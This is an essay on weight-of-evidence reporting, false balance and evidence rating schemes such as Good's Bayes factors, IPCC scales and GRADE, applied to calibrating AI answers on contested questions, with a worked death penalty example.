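Dunwoody and colleagues tested weight-of-evidence reporting on a dispute about how the brain recognises faces. One theory holds that a specialised part of the brain does it, and the other holds that people get better at it with practice. The first had more scientific support at the time. American readers saw an online story that either opened with that fact or only described the two theories. The researchers then asked which theory scientists believed and which the readers themselves believed.

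Readers who saw the statement were more likely to answer that scientists favoured the specialised-region theory. The statement affected readers' own beliefs indirectly, since those who thought scientists favoured the theory were more likely to accept it themselves. Dixon and Clarke found roughly the same chain of effects, working in the opposite direction.

Dunwoody cautioned that one experiment proves little. This one also tested an easy case, because hardly anyone has a political stake in how the brain recognises faces. A reader who distrusts climate scientists could accept that they agree with one another and still not believe them.

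Later studies had similar results. Kohl, Kim, Dunwoody and colleagues (2016) concluded in *The influence of weight-of-evidence strategies on audience perceptions of (un)certainty* that weight-of-evidence statements can remove some of the uncertainty readers feel when a story pairs a strong claim with a weak one. Imundo and Rapp found that stressing the expert consensus on climate change reduced the weight readers gave to deniers, according to Northwestern University (2022).

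The remedy seems only partial, though. Koehler tested it under conditions that should have favoured it, by giving people the exact distribution of expert opinion. He recruited 402 Americans online and showed each one an economic claim, with the percentages of a panel of leading economists who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. For example, 93% of the panel agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars, and 2% disagreed. Some participants saw only the percentages. Others also saw a short comment from one economist on each side.

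On the two claims with strong consensus, people who read the two comments perceived noticeably less agreement among the economists, even though everyone could see how few disagreed. They were also less likely to think that the economists agreed enough to guide government policy. The comments made little difference on the two claims that divided the panel. Whether the figures came before or after the comments did not affect how much agreement people perceived.

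The effect was small, with a partial eta squared of 0.028, meaning that it accounted for 2.8% of the variation in ratings that other factors didn't explain. It was even weaker, and could have been due to chance, when Koehler asked people to predict how many of 20 further economists would agree. The comments may have changed people's impressions more than their numerical predictions.

Koehler suggests several possible causes. Readers may not take into account that someone picked the dissenter because he dissents. Two opposed comments may make readers see the question as a two-way split and move their estimates towards the middle. The conflict itself may also lower their confidence. Whichever is right, if an AI answer describes two sides at equal length and then says that most experts accept the first, readers will probably infer less agreement than they would from that last statement alone.

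### Debates with science deniers

Broadcasters often can't edit a guest's claims the way a newspaper can, so they need other ways to indicate the weight of evidence. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, tested two of these in three experiments with 887 participants, nearly all of them German university students. The students read about an invented disease and a recommended vaccine, then watched a mock television debate in which a denier attacked the vaccine's safety and the health authorities' honesty. Before and after the debate, they rated their attitude to the vaccine and their intention to get it. The second and third experiments also measured their confidence in it.

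One strategy was to outnumber the deniers, with five advocates of vaccination against one denier instead of three against three. The other was to warn the audience beforehand with a short text explaining false balance in the media. The researchers also varied whether an advocate rebutted the denier or stayed silent.

The table gives the partial eta squared for each treatment's effect on how much the debate changed people's ratings. By a common rule of thumb, 0.01 is small and 0.06 is medium. "n.s." means not statistically significant.

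| Outcome | Experiment | Participants | Outnumbering | Forewarning | Rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 1 | 101 | 0.001 (n.s.) | not tested | 0.094 |
| Attitude | 2 | 390 | 0.001 (n.s.) | 0.019 | 0.059 |
| Attitude | 3 | 396 | 0.005 (n.s.) | 0.003 (n.s.) | 0.116 |
| Intention | 1 | 101 | 0.002 (n.s.) | not tested | 0.036 (n.s.) |
| Intention | 2 | 390 | under 0.001 (n.s.) | 0.037 | 0.078 |
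| Intention | 3 | 396 | 0.006 (n.s.) | 0.018 | 0.129 |
| Confidence | 2 | 390 | 0.004 (n.s.) | 0.027 | 0.108 |
| Confidence | 3 | 396 | 0.002 (n.s.) | 0.022 | 0.154 |

The denier did damage in all three experiments. Outnumbering him did not help. In the first experiment there were signs that it might if an advocate also answered him, but the two larger experiments did not confirm this. Forewarning helped a little on most measures, whether or not anyone rebutted the denier. Rebuttal had a larger effect than forewarning every time, often several times larger.

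Schmid and colleagues call both strategies weight-of-evidence strategies, but neither is quite what Dunwoody proposed. The forewarning explained false balance in general without telling viewers whether this debate had it or which side the evidence supported. Outnumbering added advocates without adding arguments. The extra advocates sat silent in the first two experiments, and in the third the larger group split the same arguments among its members. They also all worked for one agency, which may have made them seem like a single source. The null result is therefore a reason to doubt that having more advocates persuades people, but it doesn't show that giving the stronger case more space is useless.

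The participants were also well educated, and they had no prior opinions about the disease because it was fictional. Some of those who read the warning may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see.

### Whether balance is always a fault

In 2018, BBC Radio Cambridgeshire invited the Green Party campaigner Rupert Read to debate a climate change denier on the question "Is climate change real?" Read refused, and the station found someone else. Terzian (2025) uses this broadcast in *The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance* to ask what goes wrong in listeners' thinking and who is at fault.

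According to Terzian, the listener assumes both guests are credible because a respected broadcaster has treated them as worth hearing. The listener then reasons that if two credible people disagree about a fact, the most likely explanation is that the evidence does not settle it, and so suspends judgment.

The philosophers Scott Aikin and John Casey call this pattern bothsiderism, and it is often sensible. Terzian imagines someone who finds an unsigned painting and takes it to the only two experts within reach, who disagree about whether a famous artist painted it. The owner has no reason to trust one over the other and is right to stay undecided. The radio listener reasons the same way and goes wrong only because the broadcaster gave misleading evidence about the state of the debate. Terzian concludes that such listeners can be both rational and mistaken, and that most of the blame belongs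 to the broadcaster, who could have foreseen the mistake.

Simion (2016), in *Epistemic Norms and 'He Said/She Said' Reporting*, reaches a similar conclusion from the rules of ordinary conversation. People expect a speaker who is informing them to tell them as much as they need. When a reporter only quotes two politicians who contradict each other, the audience may assume that she couldn't find out more in the time she had. If she could have checked, she has misled them. Simion therefore allows this kind of reporting only when the news is too urgent to wait for the facts.

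Simion's main example is Sarah Palin's false claim in 2009 that President Obama's health plan would create "death panels". More than 60% of mainstream American outlets reported it merely as a dispute between the two camps. A month later, 30% of people in one poll believed the claim. Some would have believed it however the press covered it, so the poll doesn't show how much this style of reporting mattered.

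Neither argument shows that balance is wrong in itself. In the painting example, an even-handed report of the two experts' views would leave readers with a correct impression. Simion sets aside moral questions, matters of taste and predictions. Grimes opposes equal airtime on scientific questions but grants that treating opposing views as equally worthy is generally sensible in matters of opinion and politics. The exception for politics is too broad, because political arguments contain many factual claims, and the one about death panels was false. It would be better to draw the line between kinds of claim than between science and politics.

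The harder disagreement is over what to do with a minority view once the evidence is clearly against it. The philosopher Mikkel Gerken describes a tension between presenting diverse viewpoints and presenting the most reliable testimony, and holds that both are valuable. Dunwoody would keep the minority view and label it. Terzian doubts that a label can fully undo the credibility that a respected platform confers, which is a reason to leave the view out, and Koehler's results give this doubt some support. But if the view is left out, a reader who has already met it elsewhere gets no help in seeing why experts reject it, and may suspect that someone is hiding it.

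### A balance rule for broadcasters

From 1949, the Fairness Doctrine required licensed broadcasters in the United States to cover controversial political issues and present contrasting views on them. *AI's Political Architecture*, an essay from late 2025 on political slant in AI models, attributes the rule partly to the scarcity of frequencies, which meant the market could not be relied on to supply every relevant argument. The Federal Communications Commission repealed the doctrine in 1987, arguing in part that Americans by then had many sources of news.

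Critics said the doctrine led broadcasters to avoid controversial subjects, because covering one could oblige them to give time to everyone with a view on it. Avoiding these subjects would have broken the rule's first requirement, but a station that covers too little is probably harder to catch than one that airs a lopsided programme. The essay presents this effect as something many people believe and gives no figures, so it is plausible but not established.

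Phan and colleagues had to counteract a similar incentive when they trained a model for symmetry, because a model can easily treat both sides alike by saying little.

### From news stories to AI answers

The best-supported part of weight-of-evidence reporting is also the easiest for an AI to copy, which is to state early in an answer where the evidence lies and how far experts agree. If the user has raised a mistaken claim, the experiments by Schmid and colleagues suggest that the AI should also explain what is wrong with it. Giving each view space in proportion to its support makes sense too, mainly because of what Koehler found about evenly matched comments, although none of these experiments directly varied how much space each view received.

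An AI has less excuse than a reporter for giving both sides equal weight by default. It may judge studies badly, but it can read dozens of them in the time a reporter takes to make a phone call, so Simion's exception for urgent news would rarely apply.

AI developers share reporters' fear of seeming biased. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and a third researcher, who wrote *AI's Political Architecture*, asked a representative sample of Americans to rate AI answers to contentious political questions. Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave the highest quality ratings to answers they saw as unslanted. But the researchers chose questions with no clear right answer, such as whether to abolish the death penalty, so people might react differently to a firm answer about vaccines.

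A newspaper also chooses its subjects, so printing a debate implies that there is something to debate. A chatbot mostly answers what people ask. If a parent asks whether the MMR vaccine causes autism, the model has to discuss the idea, and doing so gives the parent little reason to think it has merit. But if the parent asks only about common side effects and the model volunteers that some people worry about autism, Terzian's argument applies almost unchanged.

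Follow-up questions make a short first answer less risky. A newspaper reader who wants to know why experts reject a claim has to look elsewhere, while a chatbot user can ask the chatbot. But the model can back away from its first answer as the conversation goes on, as one did in Cheon's study, and a test of single answers would miss this.

A newspaper's readers all see the same description of the evidence, and critics can check it, but a chatbot writes a new answer for each user. It can usefully adapt its examples and level of detail, but it might also describe the evidence as weaker to a sceptic than to everyone else, and the users would not know. Testers could check for this by asking the same factual question while posing as many different users and comparing how confident the answers sound.

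Because one model talks to millions of people, its mistakes about the weight of evidence can spread further than a newspaper's. *AI's Political Architecture* suggests that people treat AI more as an adviser than a broadcaster, which may make them more susceptible to its political cues. The essay adds that it is not yet clear whether AI affects policy attitudes more or less than other media do, so effect sizes from experiments with articles and television debates are only a rough guide to AI's effects.

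## What the state of the evidence is

A reporter who follows Dunwoody's method mostly has to find out what experts think. Someone who scores AI answers has to be more exact, because people use "the evidence" to mean its direction (which answer it favours and how strongly), its amount and quality, or how far experts agree. These can differ. For example, one well-run trial might favour a new treatment while most doctors, who learned otherwise in training, still doubt it.

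### Which way the evidence points

The statistician I. J. Good, in *Weight of Evidence*, measured direction by comparing how probable the evidence would be if a hypothesis were true and if it were false. Call the hypothesis H and the evidence E. Then P(E|H) is the probability of seeing that evidence if H is true, and P(E|not H) is the probability of seeing it if H is false. The weight of evidence in favour of H is

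W = log [ P(E|H) / P(E|not H) ]

Statisticians call the ratio in brackets the Bayes factor. If the evidence is equally probable whether or not H is true, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. A ratio above 1 supports H, and a ratio below 1 counts against it. Good used the logarithm so that separate pieces of evidence add up, like weights in the two pans of a scale.

The odds of H are the probability of H divided by the probability of not H, so a probability of 50% means odds of 1, and 80% means odds of 4. Multiplying the initial odds by the Bayes factor gives the final odds, which can be converted back to a probability. Suppose someone starts at 50% and reads a study whose result is four times as probable if H is true as if it is false. The odds go from 1 to 4, so the probability is now 80%.

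Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Alan Turing, who used the method for wartime codebreaking in 1941, measured the result in decibans, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm. A ratio of 4 is about 6 decibans. Five independent studies of that strength, all favouring H, add up to about 30 decibans, or odds of 1,024 to 1, a probability of 99.9%. Five equally strong studies on the other side subtract 30 and return the probability to 50%.

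The ratio already partly reflects the quality of a study. Suppose a badly controlled study would report a benefit 60% of the time if a treatment worked and 50% of the time if it didn't. A positive result then has a ratio of only 1.2, which raises a reader's probability that the treatment works from 50% to about 55%, however many people took part.

Simple addition also requires the studies to be independent of one another, both if H is true and if it is false. If all five favourable studies analysed the same survey, together they may provide little more evidence than one of them alone.

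Even strong evidence for a claim can leave it improbable. If someone thinks a claim has a 1% chance of being true, a study with a ratio of 4 raises that to only about 4%. In Good's example of a criminal trial, the initial probability of guilt is much smaller if the accused could be anyone in the world than if they are known to live in the village where the crime happened. People on opposite sides of a political question often start from different probabilities, so they could agree on how strong a study's evidence is and still disagree about the conclusion.

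### How much evidence there is

A reader who has seen five studies on each side and a reader who has seen none are both at 50%, but they don't seem to be in the same position.

In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes wrote that the probability of a conclusion depends on the balance between favourable and unfavourable evidence, while its weight depends on the total amount of relevant evidence. New evidence can raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight. Keynes's "weight" therefore measures the amount of evidence, unlike Good's "weight of evidence", which measures its direction.

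Keynes gave the example of two urns of black and white balls. One is known to contain equal numbers of each colour, and the proportions in the other are unknown. The probability of drawing a white ball is one half for both, but the argument for that answer has more weight for the first urn. The difference becomes visible when someone draws a white ball and puts it back. The probability for the first urn is still one half, but for the second it rises to about two thirds, assuming every proportion was equally likely beforehand.

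The philosopher James Joyce developed this idea in *How Probabilities Reflect Evidence* (2005). He distinguished the balance, weight and specificity of evidence. Specificity is how sharply the data distinguish one answer from its rivals. According to Joyce, when the evidence has more weight, further data usually change a person's confidence less.

Good's formula alone does not produce this stability in the example of the ten studies. If an eleventh study also has a ratio of 4, both readers move from 50% to 80%. But the reader who has seen the ten studies has a reason to doubt that ratio, because ten studies that each had an 80% chance of getting the right answer would split five to five only about 3% of the time.

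Suppose both readers start out thinking that studies of this kind are equally likely to be 80% accurate or no better than a coin toss. After seeing the even split, the first reader should put the chance that the studies are 80% accurate at about 10%. An eleventh study in favour of H then raises this reader's confidence in H from 50% to 53%, and the newcomer's from 50% to 65%.

A single number can't express this difference, because both readers would have given the same one. Joyce proposes using a range of probabilities when the data are too sparse or unspecific to settle on one. The newcomer might then report "anywhere from 20% to 80%". Another remedy is to report the amount of evidence separately.

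Good called Keynes's notion "crummy", but he suggested measuring it by adding up the weights while ignoring their signs. The ten studies would then score 60 decibans and the empty shelf 0. However, the total depends on how one divides up the evidence. If the first half of a study favours H by 6 decibans and the second half counts against H by 6, the study scores 0 as a whole but a total of 12 when its halves are scored separately.

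Also, new evidence may not always add weight. *Imprecise Probability and the Weight of Arguments* reports Jochen Runde's objection that new evidence can reveal that we know less than we thought. For example, a reader might learn that five of the ten studies used the same faulty data.

Keynes was unsure whether weight had much practical importance. It may have none for a simple bet on H, since both readers should accept the same odds. It matters more when someone can wait for more evidence before deciding, because another study would probably be more useful to the newcomer.

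The state of the evidence also matters for what an AI tells a user. An AI can give a claim a 50% probability because researchers have studied it a lot and their results conflict, or because almost nobody has studied it. If the AI gives the user the wrong reason, its answer is false, but a scorer who recorded only the 50% would have to give it the same mark as an answer with the right reason.

### The climate panel's two scales

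Scientists who summarise research for governments have had to deal with this problem. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body, uses one scale for confidence and another for likelihood. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the rules for using them.

Authors first rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They then rate agreement as low, medium or high. Confidence rises with both ratings and has five levels, from very low to very high. Authors choose the level by judgment rather than by formula, and they have to explain that judgment in the text.

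Confidence on this scale is not a probability. Authors who can estimate a probability use separate terms for it:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors should normally use these terms only when their confidence is high or very high. Mastrandrea and colleagues also tell them not to use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. The term would suit a draw from Keynes's first urn. For a question that nobody has studied, authors would write "limited evidence, low agreement" and give no probability. If the evidence is overwhelming, they may state a finding as fact.

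When strong evidence shows a small effect, authors state its size in the finding. For example, they might have high confidence that a measure cut emissions by between 1% and 2%. Under the guidance, authors should describe an effect as informatively as the evidence allows, even when its size is less clear. They may be able to give only its direction, or they may be able to give a rough order of magnitude, a range or a full probability distribution. An answer can therefore say firmly that a policy helped even if the size of the benefit is uncertain.

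A plausible claim that has hardly been studied might be rated "limited evidence, high agreement". Theory and an understanding of the mechanism count as evidence under these rules, so authors may still assign a level of confidence if they think they can. Otherwise they report only the ratings for evidence and agreement. They should reserve "low confidence" for matters of major concern and explain why they are reporting such a finding.

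Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both?*, notes criticism that authors applied the scales inconsistently in the panel's fifth report and that the distinctions between the scales remain unclear. One likely source of confusion is that inconsistent studies lower the rating for evidence and also tend to lower the rating for agreement. *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* adds that the stated confidence often rests on expert judgment instead of a process that others could repeat. It recommends relying on systematic reviews, which search for and assess all the relevant studies by a stated method.

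### GRADE's four levels of certainty

Medicine has a more standardised system called GRADE, which rates the certainty of the evidence on each health outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. According to BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?*, a high rating means the raters are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate. A low rating means the true effect might be markedly different from the estimate, and a very low rating means it probably is.

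Randomised trials start at high, and observational studies, in which researchers compare groups that they did not assign, start at low. Raters then look for five problems:

- risk of bias, such as many participants dropping out
- inconsistency between studies
- indirectness, such as measuring something other than the outcome that matters
- imprecision, usually because there are too few participants or events
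- publication bias, where studies with unwelcome results stay unpublished

They can also raise the rating of observational evidence, for example if the effect is very large.

Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research, puts these ratings in tables with separate columns for the size of the effect, the amount of data and the certainty. *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) gives an example table about compression stockings on long flights, and some of its rows are below.

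| Outcome | Without stockings | With stockings | Data | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep vein clots without symptoms, low-risk travellers | 10 per 1,000 | 1 per 1,000 | 2,637 people, 9 studies | High |
| Clots in surface veins | 13 per 1,000 | 6 per 1,000 | 1,804 people, 8 studies | Moderate |
| Swelling, on a 10-point scale | 6 to 9 | 4.7 points lower on average | 1,246 people, 6 studies | Low |
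| Clots in the lungs | no cases | no cases | 2,821 people, 9 studies | Not rated |

The first row is strong evidence of an effect that is small in absolute terms, since stockings spare about 9 in 1,000 low-risk travellers a symptomless clot. The third row is weak evidence of a large effect. The estimated reduction is more than half of the swelling people had without stockings, but the researchers had not validated the measure, and the people measuring swelling knew who was wearing stockings. If an answer said only that stockings "work", a reader couldn't tell these two results apart.

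The last row shows why the number of studies or participants is a poor measure of the amount of evidence. Nobody in the nine studies had a clot in the lungs, which is good evidence that such clots are rare. But it is almost no evidence about whether stockings prevent them, because the result was nearly as likely whether or not they do.

A strong rating also has to apply to a particular claim. *The GRADE Working Group clarifies the construct of certainty of evidence* (2017) defines certainty as how sure one is that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a chosen range. With good evidence of a small effect, raters could be highly certain both that a treatment has some effect and that the effect is too small for patients to care about, and two political camps can each quote only the conclusion that suits them.

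Cochrane's reviewers also have standard wordings. At moderate certainty a treatment "probably" has an effect, and at low certainty it "may" have one. Cochrane Kidney and Transplant (2017) adds "slightly" for small effects, so reviewers can vary the size and the certainty separately. At very low certainty, they write that it is uncertain whether the treatment has the effect, and when they find no studies, they say so. A plausible claim with no studies therefore gets no credit for being plausible, whereas the climate panel could give it some.

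That makes GRADE awkward to use for political questions. Few governments randomise their policies, so most of the evidence would start at low. Even the large studies of the MMR vaccine and autism would start there, because they are observational, although raters could move them up. If they stayed at low, an AI that read "low certainty" as "we don't really know" would express far too little confidence that the vaccine does not cause autism. GRADE's separate columns for size, data and certainty would suit political questions better than its starting levels.

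### When experts can stand in for the evidence

Rating evidence in either of these ways takes a team of specialists a lot of time. Asking experts what they believe is faster, and Good's arithmetic helps show when that can replace rating the evidence.

Suppose five experts have each done an independent study with a ratio of 4, and all five favour H. Together, their studies favour H by 1,024 to 1. If all five have instead read the same study, the evidence favours H by only 4 to 1, or 80%. A survey would find unanimous agreement in both cases.

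Experts can also agree because they follow one another. For example, they might announce their views in turn, each with private evidence that favours one side by 4 to 1. The first two favour H. The third has evidence against H, but the first two announcements together favour it by 16 to 1, so the odds still favour H by 4 to 1 and the third expert agrees. Later experts reason the same way. Economists call this an information cascade. A hundred experts could agree based on two people's evidence without any of them making a mistake.

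Real experts publish their data and argue about it, so a pure cascade is unlikely, but weaker forms are common enough that the climate panel warns its authors about them. Mastrandrea and colleagues note that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and that people stay too close to earlier estimates. They suggest that each author write down a judgment before the group discusses the question. Anyone who surveys experts for reference labels could ask them to do the same.

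Disagreement among experts can also be misleading. Two economists may accept the same estimate of how many jobs a policy would eliminate but disagree about whether the policy is worth it. If a survey asks only whether they support the policy, their disagreement will look like uncertainty about the facts.

Still, consensus is often the best guide for outsiders, who mostly can't judge the studies. Specialists can judge them, and may also know about failed replications and unreliable datasets that aren't in any summary. Although people dispute who counts as a specialist, an outsider who weighs the studies alone will probably make worse mistakes than one who trusts the specialists, even if the specialists are somewhat overconfident.

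The outsider can also ask how the agreement came about, which takes less expertise than judging the studies. Agreement is stronger evidence if researchers reached it with different data and methods, if critics had a fair chance to publish, and if researchers in the field have changed their views before when results contradicted them. For vaccines and autism, research teams in several countries studied different groups of children and found no link.

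### A consensus that varies by material and by decade

If experts' views can stand in for the evidence, an AI might be able to collect them from published papers. *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (Cheng, He and colleagues, June 2026) tried this on a question that physicists have not settled. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only when cold enough. In conventional ones, crystal vibrations bind electrons into pairs. Some materials superconduct at temperatures too high for this explanation, and physicists have proposed many other explanations for them.

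The team collected 179,538 papers on superconductivity from 1950 to 2025 and kept the most cited tenth from each year. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, scored each abstract from 0 to 5 on how strongly it supported each of nine mechanisms. About 5,400 papers supported at least one mechanism, and those papers gave some support to 1.8 mechanisms on average.

Support differed a great deal between families of materials and shifted over time. Explanations based on crystal vibrations dominated the early literature, but after physicists discovered copper-based superconductors called cuprates in the late 1980s, those based on magnetism and on strong repulsion between electrons quickly gained support. The discovery of superconductivity in magnesium diboride in the early 2000s strengthened the case for vibrations again. Cuprates have the most papers of any family, so a total for the whole field would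 largely reflect the views of people who study them.

The result also depended on how the team weighted the evidence. Their second analysis gave more weight to highly cited papers and to newer research techniques. A technique introduced 20 years ago counted about 37% as much as a brand-new one, and one introduced 50 years ago about 8%. This weighting increased support for some explanations of cuprates. For elemental superconductors such as lead, it moved support away from the textbook explanation, crystal vibrations.

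Cheng and colleagues take that last shift as a sign that the weighting can reveal emerging reinterpretations, but it could just as well result from a flaw in the weighting. Physicists have little reason to use the newest techniques on a question they consider closed, so the recent papers will come disproportionately from people who doubt the standard answer. The same could happen with any well-settled claim, and an AI that measured consensus this way might report a controversy where there is hardly any.

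The team repeated the scoring on 50 papers with reworded prompts, different settings and other OpenAI models. The ranking of the mechanisms stayed much the same, and changing the model made the largest difference. This shows that the scores are fairly stable, but not that they are right. The team acknowledges that the method can't tell a supportive citation from a critical one and that citations don't necessarily reflect what is true.

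A reference label for "crystal vibrations cause superconductivity" would therefore need to include a material and a date. A firm yes is correct for lead but not for cuprates. In 1975, before anyone had made a cuprate superconductor, a firm yes without naming a material would have seemed quite reasonable.

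## Which questions the evidence can answer

Physicists haven't settled what causes superconductivity in cuprates, but further experiments could tell them. No experiment could settle whether abortion is wrong. So before deciding how confident an answer should be, a scorer has to work out what kind of question the user asked. Four kinds cover most prompts:

- A *settled empirical* question is about a fact for which the evidence is strong, such as whether the MMR vaccine causes autism. A calibrated answer states the fact firmly. It can mention that some people disagree, as long as it doesn't imply that they might well be right.
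- An *open empirical* question is about a fact that the evidence leaves unclear, such as whether the death penalty deters murder. A calibrated answer admits this and explains why, for instance because the studies conflict or because hardly anyone has done any. If the evidence leans one way, the answer leans about as far.
- A *value* question is about what is right, fair or worth having, such as whether abortion is wrong. No body of data fixes how confident the answer should be, so calibration applies only to the facts it mentions along the way.
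- A *mixed* question, such as whether to abolish the death penalty, depends on both facts and values. A calibrated answer separates the two and is only as firm about each fact as the evidence allows.

Most political prompts probably mix questions of fact and value, because people mostly argue about what to do, and that depends on both what would happen and what they care about.

### What 50% means

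If an AI puts the chance that the death penalty deters murder at 50%, it implies that the question has a true answer that the evidence doesn't reveal. A good enough study would change that number. Once researchers had settled enough claims of this kind, someone could also check whether the AI's probabilities for them were calibrated.

A 50% answer to "Is abortion wrong?" could mean that half the population thinks it is wrong, which a poll can check. It could mean that abortion is wrong in about half of cases. Or it could mean that the AI is unsure which moral view is correct and gives even odds that the correct one condemns abortion.

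The last reading makes sense, and Anthropic asks for something like it. Claude's constitution treats ethics as an open field of inquiry, like unsolved problems in physics or mathematics, and suggests that Claude can try to have "calibrated uncertainty" across ethical positions. But it is hard to see how anyone could score that calibration. Good's formula needs evidence that is more probable if a claim is true than if it is false, and no medical finding is more probable if abortion is wrong than if it is permissible. Two people can accept everything biologists know about a fetus and still disagree about whether it has a right to life. Arguments might change their minds, but people who disagree about abortion often disagree about which arguments are good.

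An AI that gave a 50% chance that abortion is as bad as killing a child would in effect be taking a side, because someone who accepted that number would have a strong reason never to have an abortion. It would do better to set out the main views and what each depends on.

### The death penalty, claim by claim

People who argue about whether to abolish the death penalty make factual claims about deterrence, cost and wrongful convictions. Researchers have studied all three, mostly in the United States, and the state of the evidence differs for each.

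The evidence is least certain on whether the death penalty deters murder. The National Research Council's *Deterrence and the Death Penalty* (2012) reviewed more than three decades of American studies. Some found that executions save many lives, some that they increase homicides, and some that they make no difference. The report concluded that this research is "not informative" about which is right. Execution should be compared with the punishment a murderer would otherwise get, usually a long prison sentence, but none of the studies accounted for how severe that punishment was. The researchers also had to guess how potential murderers perceive the risk of execution. Even the actual risk is hard to calculate, because states had executed only 15% of the people sentenced to death since 1976.

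The committee stressed that a lack of evidence favours neither side. A newer study, *Estimating the effect of death penalty moratoriums on homicide rates*, used data from 1979 to 2019 to compare four states that suspended executions with weighted combinations of other states. Homicides fell slightly in all four, but not by a statistically significant amount. This is some evidence against a large deterrent effect, but the study is a weak test of what executions do because some of these states rarely executed anyone. New Jersey, for example, had executed nobody since 1963.

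Experts are more confident than the committee was. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Deterrence and the Death Penalty*, 88% of leading American criminologists said they did not believe that the death penalty deters homicide. They may have good reasons, such as knowledge of how offenders respond to other punishments. The committee judged only whether the studies provided valid evidence, not whether deterrence is plausible. Still, a grader using the survey would require a firm no, while one using the committee's review would require the AI to say that nobody knows. The second answer seems closer to right, perhaps with a slight lean against a large effect.

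The evidence on cost is much firmer. In *Fiscal Note & Local Impact Statement*, an analysis for Ohio's legislature, West (2025) says it is generally recognised that death penalty cases cost significantly more to adjudicate. They need longer trials, more expert witnesses, a separate penalty phase and extensive appeals. In Ohio, a poor defendant facing a death sentence gets two lawyers at a combined $280 an hour, while other defendants get one at about $75.

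The size of the difference is less certain. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Costs and the Death Penalty* cites a 2021 Ohio review of studies from several states, which found that capital cases cost 2.5 to 5 times as much, and in some states $1 million to $3 million more per case. But the Idaho Office of Performance Evaluations' *Financial Costs of the Death Penalty* found the available data too limited to calculate a total.

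Execution saves some prison costs, though probably not enough to change the conclusion. West puts the cost of housing one more prisoner in Ohio at $4,917 a year, so executing a prisoner 20 years before they would otherwise have died would save about $98,000.

Wrongful convictions certainly happen, but how often is uncertain. In *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death* (2014), Gross, O'Brien and colleagues estimated the rate for death sentences. Death row prisoners are exonerated unusually often, apparently because the threat of execution makes people look harder at their cases. Most eventually have their sentences reduced to life imprisonment, and their chance of exoneration then drops sharply. The researchers therefore used survival analysis, which medical researchers use when patients leave a study early, to estimate how many would be exonerated if everyone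 stayed under sentence of death. The result was at least 4.1%, which they consider a conservative estimate of the share who are innocent.

This figure measures something different from the much lower one it is sometimes compared with. Supreme Court Justice Antonin Scalia once put the error rate at 0.027%, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *In a More Rational World, 4.1 Percent of People Sentenced to Death*, but his figure was for all felony convictions.

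An exoneration also doesn't quite prove innocence. According to *Comparative perspectives on wrongful convictions*, the US registry requires an official decision that clears the person after new evidence of likely innocence. *Confessions and Denials When Guilty and Innocent* notes that not every case in the registry has a clear external test of whether the person committed the crime. An answer should therefore say firmly that American courts have sentenced innocent people to death, and give 4% as an estimate.

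This evidence alone can't settle whether to abolish the death penalty, because that also depends on whether some murderers deserve to die, whether a state may ever kill a prisoner, and how much risk of killing an innocent person is acceptable. People can also give the same fact different weight. *Examining the differential effects of information about the death penalty*, a study in Japan, predicted that a low rate of false convictions would reduce support only among people who do not see punishment mainly as retribution, and that a high rate would also reduce it among those who do.

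A calibrated answer for an American user might read:

> Part of the death penalty debate depends on facts. Seeking a death sentence costs a good deal more than seeking life imprisonment, though the difference varies by state. Courts have sentenced innocent people to death, and one estimate is that at least 4% of those sentenced to death are innocent. The studies aren't good enough to show whether the death penalty prevents more murders than long prison sentences do. The rest of the debate depends on your values. Many supporters believe that people who commit the worst murders deserve to die and that a lesser punishment fails the victims and their families. Many opponents believe that the state should never kill a prisoner, however guilty. Others could accept executions in principle but not the risk of executing someone innocent, while some supporters think careful courts can make that risk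 small enough to accept.

Both of the firm facts in this answer help the case for abolition, so some supporters of the death penalty will find the answer slanted. A supporter could fairly reply that a state could cut costs by shortening appeals, and an opponent could fairly respond that shorter appeals would leave more mistakes uncorrected. The answer could include that exchange, but it shouldn't be vague about the cost to seem balanced.

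Real models have handled the death penalty question less well. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, describes two answers from research in which Hall, Westwood and Grimmer had Americans rate AI responses. An Alibaba model said the death penalty should be abolished because it allows no second chances and human life is always valuable. The answer didn't mention victims' families or deterrence, and users saw it as left-leaning. The researchers told a Google model to be neutral, and it acknowledged uncertainty, gave strong arguments for both sides and concluded that there was no widespread consensus. That tone suits the moral disagreement, but if a model used it for the whole question, readers could conclude that the cost of the death penalty is as uncertain as its deterrent effect.

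### What to do about the value part

The sample answer gives no verdict on abolition, which is roughly what Anthropic wants by default. Anthropic compares Claude to professionals who deal with the public, most of whom don't volunteer their political opinions. A doctor can explain to a patient what an abortion involves and what the law allows without saying how she votes. An AI that withholds its opinion can still discuss the arguments, but Hall worries that a neutral stance may inadvertently reinforce the status quo, because a user who hears that both sides have a point has no particular reason to want change.

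A reticent AI also has to choose which views to describe. Wikipedia's editors aim for an article that all the major participants in a dispute would accept as an accurate account of their views. They leave out fringe positions, so someone has to decide which views are significant. The Center for Human-Compatible AI suggests including those that many people hold, or perhaps those with consequences for many people. This is fairly easy for the death penalty, but it would be harder for a question such as how much weight to give the interests of insects, where few people have a view and those who do disagree enormously.

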